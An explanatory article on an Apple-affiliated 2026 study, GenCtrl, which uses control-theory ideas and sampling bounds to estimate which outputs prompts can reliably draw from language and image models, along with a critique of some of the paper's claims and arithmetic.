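# Apple's 2026 study of how controllable generative models are (GenCtrl)

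## What did the study ask, and what does "controllable" mean in it?

GenCtrl is a method, with an accompanying software package, for estimating which outputs a user can get from a generative model (a program that produces text or pictures on request), and from how many starting points. It borrows its concepts from control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer systems that change over time. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) lists five of its seven authors at Apple: Federico Danieli, Arno Blaas, Luca Zappella, Pau Rodríguez and Xavier Suau. It lists Emily Cheng at both Apple and Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, and Carmen Amo Alonso at Stanford. Press reports often omit Stanford. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task*, for example, credits only Apple and Pompeu Fabra.

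The paper appeared on arXiv as a preprint on 9 January 2026. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, accepted it for 2026, and Apple's programme for the event, *International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2026* (2026), lists it as a poster in Rio de Janeiro on 23 April. The conference's own website gives a slightly different title, *A Formal Controllability Toolkit for Black-Box Generative Models*. Apple's research page on the paper is dated 6 March 2026. The code is public as ml-genctrl, a library for the machine-learning toolkit PyTorch. Users supply a model, sets of starting points and prompts, and a program that scores the outputs. The library then runs the conversations and returns the estimates.

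People try to get a generative model to do what they want by wording the prompt carefully, training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour (fine-tuning), or altering the numbers inside the model while it runs (steering). Most research in this area proposes better methods of these kinds. Cheng and colleagues ask a more basic question: "are these models truly controllable in the first place?" They find that controllability is "surprisingly fragile" and varies with the model, the task and the prompt. Controllability here is a technical term for which measurable results a given set of prompts can bring about, not whether a person can supervise a model or switch it off.

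### Language models, image models and prompts

A language model takes in a text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. The model can also draw the token at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can give different outputs. Cheng and colleagues ran their language tasks both ways but focused on greedy decoding, which they say suits tasks with a definite goal.

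A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. For both kinds of model, the prompt is the text the user supplies.

With language models, the prompt can contain the bare request or it can contain worked examples as well. A request without examples is a zero-shot prompt; one with five examples is a five-shot prompt. The model itself stays the same, and the examples are just more text for it to continue from. In one of the study's tasks the user wants a string of a certain number of characters. The zero-shot prompt states the number and adds an instruction to write nothing else. The five-shot prompt, which Cheng and colleagues print in their appendix, first gives "Hi" as a string of 2 characters, "Hello" for 5, "abcdefg" for 7, "Cars" for 4 and "classifier" for 10. (The task only covers lengths from 1 to 10, so for half of the possible requests the five-shot prompt already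 contains a correct answer that the model could copy.)

### A conversation as a control system

A heated room with a thermostat is a simple control system. The room's temperature is the system's state. The heat from the heater is the input, which is how something outside the room changes that state. The thermometer reading is the output. The thermostat compares the reading with the temperature set on the dial and turns the heater on or off accordingly. Using the output to choose the next input is called feedback.

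Before designing a thermostat, it helps to know what the heater can do. A small heater in a draughty room may never get it above 18 degrees, whatever thermostat controls it. What the heater can do also depends on the starting temperature. It can warm a room from 15 degrees to 20, but it can't cool one from 28 to 20.

Cheng and colleagues describe a conversation with a generative model in the same terms. The state is text or, with an image model, a picture. It begins as the starting context (the paper's "initial state"), which is whatever is in the conversation before the user makes the request. After each turn, the state is the model's latest output. The inputs are the user's messages. A measuring function (the paper's "readout map") takes the place of the thermometer. It is a rule or program that turns the model's output into a value. For string length, it counts characters.

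The paper illustrates this with a short exchange. The user asks for a string of 5 characters, and the model produces "A string", which has 8, counting the space. The user points out the error and tells the model to try again. The next output, "Cake", has 4 characters, which overshoots the target. After another correction, the model produces "Cakes", and the measuring function returns 5. The paper uses this exchange to explain the set-up and does not report it as an experimental result.

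The analogy is loose in two ways. An engineer can write equations for how a heater warms a room, but nobody has usable equations for how a message changes a language model's next output. The method therefore treats the model as a black box, using only its prompts and outputs and not its internals. A model's next output can also depend on everything earlier in the conversation, not only on the latest output.

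In the language model experiments, a program writes the feedback by filling in a template. Each conversation runs for up to five turns. For string length, the feedback includes whether the last string was too long or too short, along with the requested and actual lengths. This feedback is fairly generous, since a real user would rarely count the characters and would find it even harder to rate a story as 12.27 percent formal.

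Cheng and colleagues ask whether any of the messages they allow would produce a particular result. Working out which message to send would be the equivalent of building the thermostat. Control engineers call this controller design, and the study leaves it for later work.

### Reachable, controllable, calibrated

According to Cheng and colleagues, existing methods for controlling generative models rest on three assumptions that researchers seldom test.

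One is that the desired output is reachable, meaning that some message or sequence of messages leads to it from a given context. The reachable set contains all such output values, and it depends on which messages the user may send. Suppose the only permitted message is "Write a string of N characters", with N from 1 to 10. A length of 5 is reachable if at least one of those ten requests produces a 5-character string, even if it isn't the request for 5. If none of them does, length 5 counts as unreachable, even if different wording would have produced it. An unreachable result therefore doesn't show that the model cannot write five characters.

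Another assumption is that the output is reachable from any starting context, and this is what "controllable" means in the study. Suppose a model produces a 5-character string when the conversation opened with a greeting, but never does so when it opened with a remark about the weather. Length 5 is then reachable from the greeting, yet the model is not controllable to length 5 across both openings. Demanding success from literally every possible opening would be very strict, so the study uses a relaxed version, which asks for at least 90 percent of them. The values that pass make up the controllable set, and coverage is the fraction of all possible values that the estimated controllable set contains. For the formality task, Cheng and colleagues had another language model, Mistral-7B, write the conversation openings, which have nothing to do with the task that follows. (The exact definitions,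 and the number of conversations needed for a reliable estimate, are the subject of the next section.)

The remaining assumption is calibration, which the paper also calls faithfulness. It means that the output value matches the value requested. If a thermostat's dial is set to 20 and the room settles at 23 degrees, the thermostat is badly calibrated. But anyone who works out that the dial should be set to 17 can still get the room to 20 degrees.

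A model can be controllable without being calibrated. Suppose a model outputs 7 whenever the user asks for an even number and 12 whenever the user asks for an odd number, from every starting context and no matter how often the user corrects it. Both kinds of number are reachable from every context, so the model is fully controllable, with a coverage of 1. Its calibration is as bad as possible because every answer is wrong. A user can still get either kind of number by asking for the other, but only after noticing the pattern.

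Conversely, a model can look well calibrated on average even though one value is unreachable from too many starting contexts. Suppose there are 100 starting contexts, and the model handles requests for both even and odd numbers correctly in 85 of them. In the other 15, it outputs an even number whatever the user asks for. If the user makes each request once from each context, the model gets 185 out of 200 right, or 92.5 percent, which suggests good calibration. But odd numbers are reachable from only 85 percent of the contexts. That is below the 90 percent threshold, so the controllable set contains only "even" and coverage is one half.

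When the request is a number on a scale, calibration is a matter of degree, which Cheng and colleagues measure in three ways. Spearman's rank correlation shows whether the output value rises with the requested value, and Pearson's correlation shows whether it does so in a straight line. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the requested and output values. A model that always writes two characters too many would have perfect scores on both correlations and a mean absolute error of 2. Its coverage of the range from 1 to 10 would be 0.8, because requests for 1 to 10 characters would give strings of 3 to 12, never 1 or 2. The user could get those two lengths by asking for minus one or zero characters, but the experiment's prompts don't include those requests.

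### What the study tested

The framework applies in principle to any way of influencing a model, including fine-tuning and steering. The experiments cover only prompting, because that is how most people use these models.

For language, Cheng and colleagues mainly compare three chat models: SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba and Gemma3-4B from Google. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In some tasks they also compare Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They shorten the names of the four image models to FLUX-s, FLUX-d, SDXL and DMD2.

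| Task | Possible requests | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write an even or odd number | even, odd | SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B |
| Write a string of a given length | 1 to 10 characters | the same three, plus the Qwen3 size comparison |
| Write a sentence with a given average word length | 2 to 10 letters | the same three, plus the Qwen3 size comparison |
| Write a text of a given formality | 0 to 100 percent | the same three, plus the Qwen3 size comparison |
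| Draw a given number of objects | 0 to 20 | FLUX-s, FLUX-d, SDXL, DMD2 |
| Draw an object in a given position | four corners or the centre | the same four |
| Draw a picture of a given colour saturation | 0 to 100 percent | the same four |

The counting and position tasks each cover 80 kinds of object from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The image models get one turn, with no corrections. In the counting task they also always start from an empty context, so that experiment, unlike the language experiments, can't show whether a result holds across different starting contexts.

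Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose easy tasks, which they regard as a lower bound on the difficulty of real applications. Some are also easy to score. A few lines of code can check whether a number is odd or count the characters in a string. Formality and the number of objects in a picture are harder to measure reliably. The study uses a neural network to rate the formality of texts and an automatic object detector to count objects. Either can make mistakes, which would then look like failures of the model under test.

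## How does the method measure what a model can be made to produce?

GenCtrl estimates what a set of prompts can make a model produce by running a random sample of conversations. Certainty would require trying every prompt from every starting context, which is impossible even for the formality task, where the user can request any percentage from 0 to 100 and the conversation can open in countless ways. Two theorems give the number of conversations needed for a reliable estimate.

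### From conversations to sets of values

Cheng and colleagues call a conversation with a generative model a dialogue process and define it by six ingredients, written (φ, T, X, U, h, Y). T is the sequence of turns, X is the set of possible states (texts or pictures), U is the set of messages the user may send, and Y is the set of values that the measuring function h can return. The model is φ, which turns everything in the conversation so far into the next output:

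x₀ = starting context,  xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀),  yₜ = h(xₜ)

In the string-length task, u₀ is the request for a certain number of characters, x₁ is the model's first string, y₁ is its length, and u₁ is the first correction. The rule for picking tokens is part of φ, so the same model is a different system under greedy decoding than under random sampling.

In this notation, the reachable set from x₀ after t turns is:

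R(x₀, U, t) = {ỹ in Y : some u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = ỹ}

The strict version of the controllable set Cₜ contains only the values that are in the reachable set of every starting context.

(The main text of the paper has a slightly different formula. It calls a system controllable on a set of values Y′ if the reachable set from every context equals Y′. Read literally, a model would fail this test if one context allowed an extra value that the others did not. The explanation next to the formula and the definition in the appendix both fit the intersection, so that is the sensible reading.)

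### Why a box around the results is too generous

GenCtrl adapts a method that Devonport and Arcak, two engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, described in *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification* (2019). The method estimates where a physical system could end up when researchers can run or simulate it but cannot analyse its equations. They pick starting states and inputs at random, run the system each time, and draw the smallest box that contains all the end points.

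A box in n dimensions has 2n faces. Devonport and Arcak proved that the following number of runs is enough:

m ≥ (2n/ε) · log(2n/δ)

Here and below, log is the natural logarithm. With this many runs, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the box is good, meaning that a further random run would land outside it with probability at most ε. They tested the method on a model of a motorised leg brace that helps its wearer stand up from a chair. Six of the model's 18 dimensions are the angles and speeds of the joints, and the other twelve are body measurements that vary between wearers. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 7,554 simulated runs.

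A box makes sense for a leg brace, because a small change in the input usually moves the end point only a little, and the end points fill the space between the extremes. A language model with a vocabulary of |Σ| tokens, however, can write at most |Σ|^τ different texts of τ tokens. Under greedy decoding each prompt gives only one text, so a user also can't get more texts than the number of prompts they try. The formality scores of these texts are therefore separate points on a continuous scale. Cheng and colleagues call this the discrete bottleneck. It also affects image models that take text prompts, unless they add randomness of their own, which lets them produce a continuous range of results.

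Separate points have no length, so any interval drawn around them is too large, but in practice the problem is wide gaps. Suppose a model's texts all score either 0.05 or 0.95 for formality, whatever the user requests. The smallest interval around these scores runs from 0.05 to 0.95, which would suggest that the user can get a half-formal text. Changing the shape of the box doesn't help. Devonport and Arcak fit a ball to the data in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, and a ball would cover the same gap.

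GenCtrl deals with this by allowing a tolerance, γ, around each individual result. The γ-quantized reachable set contains every value within γ of one that the model can be made to produce:

R^γ(x₀, U, t) = {ỹ in Y : some u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give |yₜ − ỹ| ≤ γ}

If the method measures several properties at once, each has to be within γ, which is 0.1 in the experiments. With that value, the estimate in the example above would run from 0 to 0.15 and from 0.85 to 1. It would cover 30 percent of the scale, compared with 90 percent for the interval.

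This tolerance is still fairly wide. A text with a score of 0.5 counts as reaching everything from 0.4 to 0.6, so five texts with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would cover the whole formality scale. Tasks measured in categories, such as even or odd, or in whole numbers, such as the length of a string, need no tolerance.

### How many conversations from one starting context?

The method divides the possible values into N bins to calculate how many conversations it needs. Each category or whole number is its own bin. A continuous scale is split into bins of width γ, so formality has ten bins. Any two values in the same bin are at most γ apart, so one result anywhere in a bin covers the whole bin.

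Sampling cannot reliably find values that almost never occur. The method's guarantee therefore covers only bins in which a random conversation ends with a probability of at least p, a threshold that Cheng and colleagues set to 0.05. They call these bins the p-approximate reachable set.

The meaning of this probability depends on the experiment. In the formality task, the software picks the requested percentage uniformly at random from the whole scale, and a template determines all later feedback. Under greedy decoding, the request is therefore the only source of randomness, and a bin passes the threshold if at least 5% of requests lead to it. If the model samples its tokens at random, the probability also reflects that randomness.

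Algorithm 1a estimates the reachable set from one starting context. It draws a random sequence of user messages, runs the conversation to turn t and measures the output, repeating this m times. It then returns the values it found if the measure is categorical, or all values within γ of those it found if the measure is continuous.

Theorem 1 gives the number of conversations, m. The proof needs only a few steps:

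1. Take a bin with a probability of at least p. One conversation misses it with a probability of at most 1 − p.
2. The conversations are independent, so all m of them miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m.
3. There are at most N such bins. The chance of missing at least one of them is no more than the sum of the chances of missing each, which is at most N(1 − p)^m.
4. For this to be no more than δ, m must be at least log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).
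5. It takes at least N conversations to hit N bins, so Cheng and colleagues also require m to be at least N.

The result is:

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With this many conversations, the estimate contains the whole p-approximate reachable set with a probability of at least 1 − δ. (The paper often writes "confidence δ = 0.05", which means 95 percent confidence.)

For formality, N = 10 and p = δ = 0.05. The formula gives log(0.005) / log(0.95) = 103.3, which rounds up to 104 conversations. The bound on the chance of missing a bin is 10 × 0.95^103, or 5.08 percent, after 103 conversations and 4.82 percent after 104.

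This proof does not depend on how the model works. It does require the measured values to lie in a bounded range, so that a finite number of bins can cover them, and the conversations to be independent draws.

The reasoning closely follows Devonport and Arcak. In their proof, each of the 2n faces of the box has a strip next to it with a probability of ε/2n, and the box is good if at least one run lands in every strip. Cheng and colleagues replace the strips with bins, and they measure a property of the output instead of the state of the system. For a single scale and ε = δ = 0.05, the older formula gives 148 runs, about as many as the newer method needs. However, ε limits the total probability outside the box. The threshold p applies to each bin separately, so several bins just below it can add up to well over 5 percent.

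### A check on Gemma3-4B

Cheng and colleagues tested Theorem 1 on a real model. They asked Gemma3-4B for texts of random formality in a single turn, with no worked examples and an empty starting context. The model drew its tokens at random. They scored 10,000 responses to approximate the true distribution and identify the bins with a probability of at least 5 percent. Then they ran Algorithm 1a 200 times and counted how often the estimate contained all of those bins.

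With 104 conversations, it did so in more than 95 percent of the runs, as the theorem predicts. About 40 would have been enough, so the formula gave roughly 2.5 times the number needed.

Some slack is expected because the formula has to work for the worst case, in which every bin that counts is only just above the threshold. A real model puts much more probability on some bins, so those bins turn up quickly in the sample. The tolerance helps too, since a result near the edge of one bin also covers most of its neighbour. Cheng and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check, and it covers only one model and one task. The amount of slack will depend on how a model's outputs spread over the bins.

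### The cost of more detail

The threshold p has the strongest effect on m, the number of conversations needed. With ten bins and δ = 0.05, lowering p from 0.05 to 0.001 raises m from 104 to 5,296. The number of bins matters much less if p stays the same. Going from ten bins to a hundred at p = 0.05 raises m only from 104 to 149.

But p can't stay the same if the number of bins keeps growing. The bins' probabilities add up to 1, so at most 20 bins can have a probability of 5 percent or more. If a model spreads its outputs evenly over a hundred bins, each has a probability of 1 percent, which is below the threshold, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Cheng and colleagues note in their appendix that p should not exceed 1/N. If p shrinks as 1/N, m grows roughly as N log N. It is 51 for ten bins, 757 for a hundred and 9,899 for a thousand.

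Measuring several properties together quickly increases the number of bins, since three properties with ten bins each make a thousand combinations. The number grows more slowly if the properties depend on each other and many combinations never occur. For complicated cases, the paper suggests using fewer, broader bins, such as one for safe outputs and one for unsafe outputs.

The appendix also contains an error that would leave a user with too small a sample. In an example about controlling a toxicity score, with eight bins, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, it gives the required number of scores as 2,204, but the formula gives 5,073. Using a base-10 logarithm in the numerator and a natural logarithm in the denominator produces the lower figure.

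### From one starting context to many

Devonport and Arcak's method samples starting states and inputs together and estimates one box for all the results, so it can't show whether a result is reachable from every starting state or only from a few. GenCtrl's main addition is to estimate a separate reachable set for each starting context and compare the sets.

For each bin, Cheng and colleagues define μ as the proportion of starting contexts from which that bin has a probability of at least p. The α-controllable set contains the bins for which μ is at least 1 − α. In the experiments α is 0.1, so μ must be at least 90 percent.

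The paper illustrates this with four starting contexts: an empty one, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey". The user may ask for a sentence of any length from 1 to 10. Suppose the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four contexts, though not necessarily the same three. With α = 0.25, a length must be reachable from at least 75 percent of the contexts, so the α-controllable set is {2, 3, 5, 8}. With α = 0.1, the set would be empty.

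Algorithm 1b estimates this set. It draws k starting contexts at random, runs Algorithm 1a from each and keeps only the values that appear in all k reachable sets.

This is stricter than the definition. In the example, every length is unreachable from one of the four contexts, so no length is left once the algorithm has drawn all four. The correct answer for α = 0.25 is {2, 3, 5, 8}. The paper's own example thus contradicts its footnote, which states that the estimate always contains the true α-controllable set. The effect is large with the 61 contexts used in the experiments. A value that is reachable from 95 percent of all contexts belongs to the set for α = 0.1, but the chance that it is reachable from all 61 is only 0.95^61, or 4.4 percent. Even for a value reachable from 99 percent of contexts, the chance is only 54 percent. The next section discusses how this affects the interpretation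 of a "not controllable" verdict.

Theorem 2 deals with the opposite error, in which the estimate contains values that don't belong there. It gives the number of starting contexts:

k ≥ log(ε · δ_C) / log(1 − α)

The proof starts from a value that is reachable from less than a share 1 − α of the contexts. The chance that k random contexts all reach it is at most (1 − α)^k, which is 0.16 percent for α = 0.1 and k = 61. The total error is the sum of μ over the values wrongly included in the estimate, and ε is the largest error allowed. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds ε with a probability of at most its average divided by ε. If (1 − α)^k / ε is no more than δ_C, the error therefore stays below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ_C, and solving for k gives the formula.

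This assumes that the k reachable sets are correct. If each is incorrect with probability at most δ_R, all k are correct with probability at least (1 − δ_R)^k. The overall confidence is therefore at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k.

However, the proof has a gap because it assumes that each estimated reachable set contains only bins with a probability of at least p, but Theorem 1 guarantees only that those bins are included. Suppose a bin has a probability of 6 percent from a fifth of the contexts and 4 percent from the rest. By the definition, only a fifth of the contexts reach it, so it falls well short of belonging to the controllable set. Yet 204 conversations, the number used for formality, would almost certainly produce it at least once from any context, and it would very probably remain in the estimate after all 61 rounds.

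A slightly different guarantee does hold. If Algorithm 1a would find a given bin from fewer than 90 percent of contexts, that bin has at most a 0.16 percent chance of remaining after 61 rounds. With ten bins, the chance that any such bin remains is at most 1.6 percent. This guarantee is nearly as good in practice, because the model did produce those bins, just less often than the threshold p requires.

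### The sample sizes in the experiments

Cheng and colleagues used the same settings in all their controllability experiments:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ | tolerance on a continuous scale | 0.1 |
| p | lowest probability at which a bin counts as reachable | 0.05 |
| α | share of starting contexts that may fail | 0.1 |
| ε | tolerated error in the controllable set | 0.05 |
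| δ | tolerated chance that the whole estimate is wrong | 0.05 |

The 104 conversations calculated earlier are enough for one starting context, but not for 61. If each reachable set had a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all 61 were correct could be as low as 4.4 percent. For the overall confidence to be 95 percent, each set's chance of being correct must be far closer to 100 percent.

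There is some freedom in how to divide the tolerated 5 percent between δ_C and δ_R. A smaller δ_C means more starting contexts, and a smaller δ_R means more conversations from each. The software tries a grid of 250 values for each and picks the pair that needs the fewest conversations in total. One pair that works for formality is δ_C = 0.0324 and δ_R = 0.0003:

- Theorem 2 gives k = log(0.05 × 0.0324) / log(0.9) = 60.98, so 61 starting contexts.
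- Theorem 1 gives m = log(0.0003/10) / log(0.95) = 203.03, so 204 conversations from each.
- The overall confidence is 0.9676 × 0.9997^61, which is just over 0.95.

Cheng and colleagues report these numbers for the formality task. Running 204 conversations from each of 61 contexts gives 12,444 conversations for each model and type of prompt, and up to 62,220 texts if every conversation runs to five turns. Using 59 contexts would require 214 conversations from each, or 12,626 in total.

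The other language tasks also use 61 starting contexts, but the number of conversations from each doesn't always match the formula. The last column below gives the result of Theorem 1 for δ_R = 0.0003.

| Task | Bins | Conversations per context | Total | Theorem 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even or odd number | 2 | 2 | 122 | 172 |
| String length | 10 | 10 | 610 | 204 |
| Formality | 10 | 204 | 12,444 | 204 |
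| Average word length | 80 | 450 | 27,450 | 244 |

For even and odd numbers and for string length, the number of conversations equals the number of possible requests, probably because the software ran each request once. Under greedy decoding this is enough, and better than a random sample, because repeating a request from the same starting context would produce the same conversation. For even and odd numbers, two conversations therefore show everything the two requests can do from that context.

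The argument fails when the model draws its tokens at random, because the same request can then lead to different outputs. Yet Cheng and colleagues state that they used the same sample sizes for those runs. Two conversations per context are far fewer than 172, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover the even/odd results with random decoding, nor does it cover those for string length.

For average word length, the experiment uses more conversations than the formula requires, but the 5 percent threshold is too high for 80 bins, because at most a quarter of them can pass it. A model that followed every request perfectly would spread its sentences evenly over the range, giving each bin a probability of 1.25 percent. No bin would pass, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about that model. Lowering the threshold, p, to 1/80 would take about 1,000 conversations per context. Using only 450 probably makes little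 difference to the estimates, because with evenly spread results and a tolerance of 0.1 letters on either side, such a model would still show close to full coverage.

### Scoring controllability and calibration

The main score for controllability is coverage, which the paper writes as cvg:

cvg = |Y ∩ Ĉₜ| / |Y|

Ĉₜ is the estimated controllable set. The bars mean the number of values for categories and whole numbers, and length for a continuous scale.

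The calibration scores compare the first request, u₀, with the output value at turn t, yₜ. The formula for Pearson's correlation, R, is:

R = Σ(u − ū)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(u − ū)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The bars over u and y mark averages. Spearman's correlation, ρ, uses the same formula but replaces each value with its rank. The mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average of |u − y|.

Suppose a user requests formality levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent and gets texts that score 50, 55, 60 and 95 percent. The scores are in the right order, so ρ is 1. They don't rise in a straight line with the requested levels, so R is 0.89 rather than 1. The errors are 30, 15, 0 and 15 percentage points, so the mean absolute error is 15 points, or 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cheng and colleagues calculate that texts of random formality would have an error of one third.

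Correlations make no sense for categories such as even and odd or the corners of a picture, so for these tasks the paper reports accuracy (the share of requests that the model got right) and the F1 score. The F1 score combines two proportions for each category and is high only if both are high. For even numbers, these are the share of requests for an even number that led to one and the share of even numbers produced that came from such a request.

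In the language experiments, Cheng and colleagues calculate the calibration scores separately for each of the 61 starting contexts. The spread of the results shows how much the opening of the conversation affects the model's accuracy. The object-counting experiment has only one starting context, so they calculate a score for each of the 80 kinds of object instead.

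## What does a verdict of "controllable" or "not controllable" guarantee?

"Controllable" is the stronger of GenCtrl's two verdicts, because a value is in the estimated controllable set only if the model produced it from every starting context in the sample. A missing value is much weaker evidence, since it means only that the model failed to produce the value from at least one of those contexts. Both verdicts apply only to the prompts, starting contexts and measuring function used in the experiment.

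### The choices behind a verdict

Cheng and colleagues write that the guarantees "do not transfer to new choices of these variables", and that whoever runs the test is responsible for choosing the variables.

The input distribution includes both the permitted prompts and how often the software draws each one. For example, a model might write very informal texts only when the user requests a formality below 3 percent. If the software draws requests evenly from the whole scale, 3 percent of conversations end in a very informal text. That is below the 5 percent threshold, so by the study's definition such texts are not reachable. If half of the requests were below 3 percent, such texts would easily count as reachable, even though the model and the permitted prompts are the same.

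Cheng and colleagues call their method "distribution-free", meaning that the formula for the number of conversations works for any distribution. The resulting set can still differ between distributions. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) propose estimates of this kind as certificates that a regulator could adopt. They write that such a certificate "holds independent of any particular prompt distribution". Amo Alonso also co-authored GenCtrl, but the claim is wrong for GenCtrl because its definition of "reachable" contains a probability that depends on the prompts drawn. Devonport and Arcak, whose method GenCtrl adapts, also begin by choosing a distribution over starting states and inputs.

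The starting contexts matter in the same way. In the formality task, "90 percent of starting contexts" means 90 percent of the openings that Mistral-7B would write at particular settings, not 90 percent of the conversations people have with chatbots. Cheng and colleagues cite Wolf and colleagues' finding that models need longer conversations to succeed when earlier text conflicts with the task. Openings unrelated to formality avoid this difficulty. A long exchange in slang, followed by a request for formal text, would be a harder test.

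The values a model can reach depend on the function that measures its output. For example, the answer "A string" has 8 characters if the program counts the space and 7 if it doesn't, so a model that always gave this answer would reach a different length under each rule. Similarly, replacing the neural network that rates formality could change the score of every text.

### What "unreachable" leaves open

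If a bin is missing from the estimate for a single starting context, then by Theorem 1 either its probability is below 5 percent or the sample was unlucky. Cheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that a target missing from the estimate is unreachable with a probability of at least 1 − δ. But δ describes how often the procedure goes wrong, not how likely a particular target is to be unreachable, and they also leave out the threshold p.

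The threshold matters because a bin can fall below it and still be reachable. The zero-shot formality template prints the requested percentage with two decimals, which allows 10,001 different requests. Under greedy decoding, about 500 of them must lead to a bin for it to pass the threshold. If only 100 do, a sample of 204 conversations has a 13 percent chance of missing the bin. If only ten do, the chance is 82 percent, yet a user who knew one of those ten requests could get the result every time. Running all 10,001 requests from one context would show every bin reachable from it, but would take 49 times as many conversations.

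A model judged "not controllable" with one set of prompts might be controllable with others. With zero-shot prompts, Gemma3-4B covers only about half of the formality scale after five turns. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that "no admissible sequence of interventions" can bring the model to the rest. The sample contains only about 2 percent of the possible requests, so it doesn't establish this even for the zero-shot template. When Cheng and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, the same model reached the whole scale.

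Cheng and colleagues also report checking by hand that some input leads to each end of the formality scale. They don't say whether one of the tested models wrote the texts.

### One failure in 61

As the previous section showed, a value reachable from 95 percent of all contexts belongs in the α-controllable set, but it has only a 4.4 percent chance of being reachable from all 61 sampled contexts and so staying in the estimated set. Cheng and colleagues' footnote claim of "no false negatives" is therefore wrong.

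The proof of Theorem 2 doesn't support the footnote either. It shows that values below the 90 percent threshold are unlikely to be kept, but a value exactly at the threshold, which belongs in the set, has the same 0.16 percent chance of being kept. The theorem doesn't depend on the footnote, because it only limits the error from wrongly included values.

The footnote would be correct for α = 0, when a value has to be reachable from every context. As the sample of contexts grows, the estimate shrinks towards the set of values that meet this stricter requirement. With only 61 contexts, a value already needs to be reachable from 98.9 percent of all contexts to have a 50 percent chance of staying in the estimate, and from 99.9 percent to have a 95 percent chance.

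A missing value therefore shows that at least one of the 61 contexts failed, not that more than 10 percent of all contexts would. The number of failures would be more informative. If exactly 10 percent of all contexts fail, a sample of 61 has a 4.9 percent chance of containing two failures or fewer, and a 3.8 percent chance of containing eleven or more. So for a single value chosen in advance, at the 5 percent significance level, two failures or fewer would be evidence that the value belongs in the set, and eleven or more would be evidence that it doesn't. Three to ten failures would be inconclusive. GenCtrl gives the same verdict for one failure as for 61, but its algorithms return every conversation, so users can count the failures without running the model again.

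Amo Alonso and Pavone recognise that the strict rule is "brittle", since a single adversarial context can empty the set. They describe a more lenient rule that keeps a value if at least the required share of the sampled contexts reach it. With 61 contexts and α = 0.1, that means 55. However, they keep the old formula for the number of contexts, which assumes that every context has to succeed. The table gives the chance that a value stays in the estimate under the strict rule, under a rule that allows two failures, and under the lenient rule:

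| Share of all contexts that reach the value | Belongs in the set? | All 61 must succeed | At least 59 | At least 55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | no | 0.005% | 0.3% | 17% |
| just under 90% | no | 0.2% | 5% | 59% |
| 95% | yes | 4% | 41% | 97% |
| 99% | yes | 54% | 98% | almost 100% |

The lenient rule rarely omits a value well above the threshold, but it is more likely than not to include one just below it. Sampling more contexts would reduce both errors, except for values right at the threshold. Under the strict rule, sampling more contexts only removes more values.

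### What a value in the controllable set shows

The strict rule makes a "controllable" verdict more convincing. If 5 percent or more of contexts failed to produce a value, the chance of 61 successes in a row would be at most 4.4 percent. The verdict is therefore good evidence that about 95 percent of contexts succeed, which is more than the 90 percent the study claims.

When coverage is 1, the guarantee applies to the whole range at once, because the model produced every value from each of the 61 contexts. Definition 6 alone does not ensure this, because ten values could each fail in a different tenth of the contexts. All ten would then belong to the set, but the model could not produce all of them from any single context.

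But in the formality task, one hit in 204 conversations is enough for success from a context. The very informal texts in the earlier example had a probability of 3 percent, so by the definition they are not reachable. If that probability were the same from every context, 204 conversations would have a 99.8 percent chance of producing at least one such text, and the bin would have an 88 percent chance of staying in the estimate after all 61 contexts. That second chance falls to 37 percent for a bin with a probability of 2 percent, and to 0.02 percent for a bin with a probability of 1 percent. In practice, the cut-off for the formality task is therefore between 2 and 3 percent instead of 5.

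A value also counts as a hit whichever request produces it. Suppose a model writes a half-formal text after one opening only when the user asks for 30 percent, and after another only when the user asks for 80 percent. The half-formal text can still be in the controllable set, but the user has to know which request suits which opening. Cheng and colleagues interpret coverage as showing that a "controller" exists, meaning a rule for choosing the right request, but they don't provide one. Without it, a user who keeps restarting the conversation with random requests would need an average of 20 attempts to get a value that has a 5 percent chance of appearing each time.

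*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* similarly distinguishes producibility, the quality and breadth of what a model can generate, from steerability, whether a user with a specific goal can get an output that satisfies it. Coverage is closer to producibility, although it counts only what particular prompts produce. The calibration scores are closer to steerability because they compare each output with the request that led to it.

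### Greedy and random decoding

Under greedy decoding, repeating a request from the same context gives the same text, so one success shows that the request works from that context. Only the choice of requests and contexts is random. Cheng and colleagues therefore call controllability in this case exact, or exact to within the tolerance γ.

If the model picks its tokens at random, a hit shows only that the value occurred once. In the extreme case, a model could ignore the user and write even and odd numbers equally often. With enough conversations, both kinds would turn up from every context and coverage would be 1. Under greedy decoding, a model that ignored the user would give the same answer to both requests, so coverage could be at most one half. Random decoding can thus raise coverage without giving the user any more control. The problem would show up in the accuracy score, because the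 model would be right only half of the time.

Cheng and colleagues say that the estimate for a randomly decoded model describes a best or worst case. It includes outputs that the user wants and might get with luck, as well as unwanted ones that happen often enough to appear in the sample.

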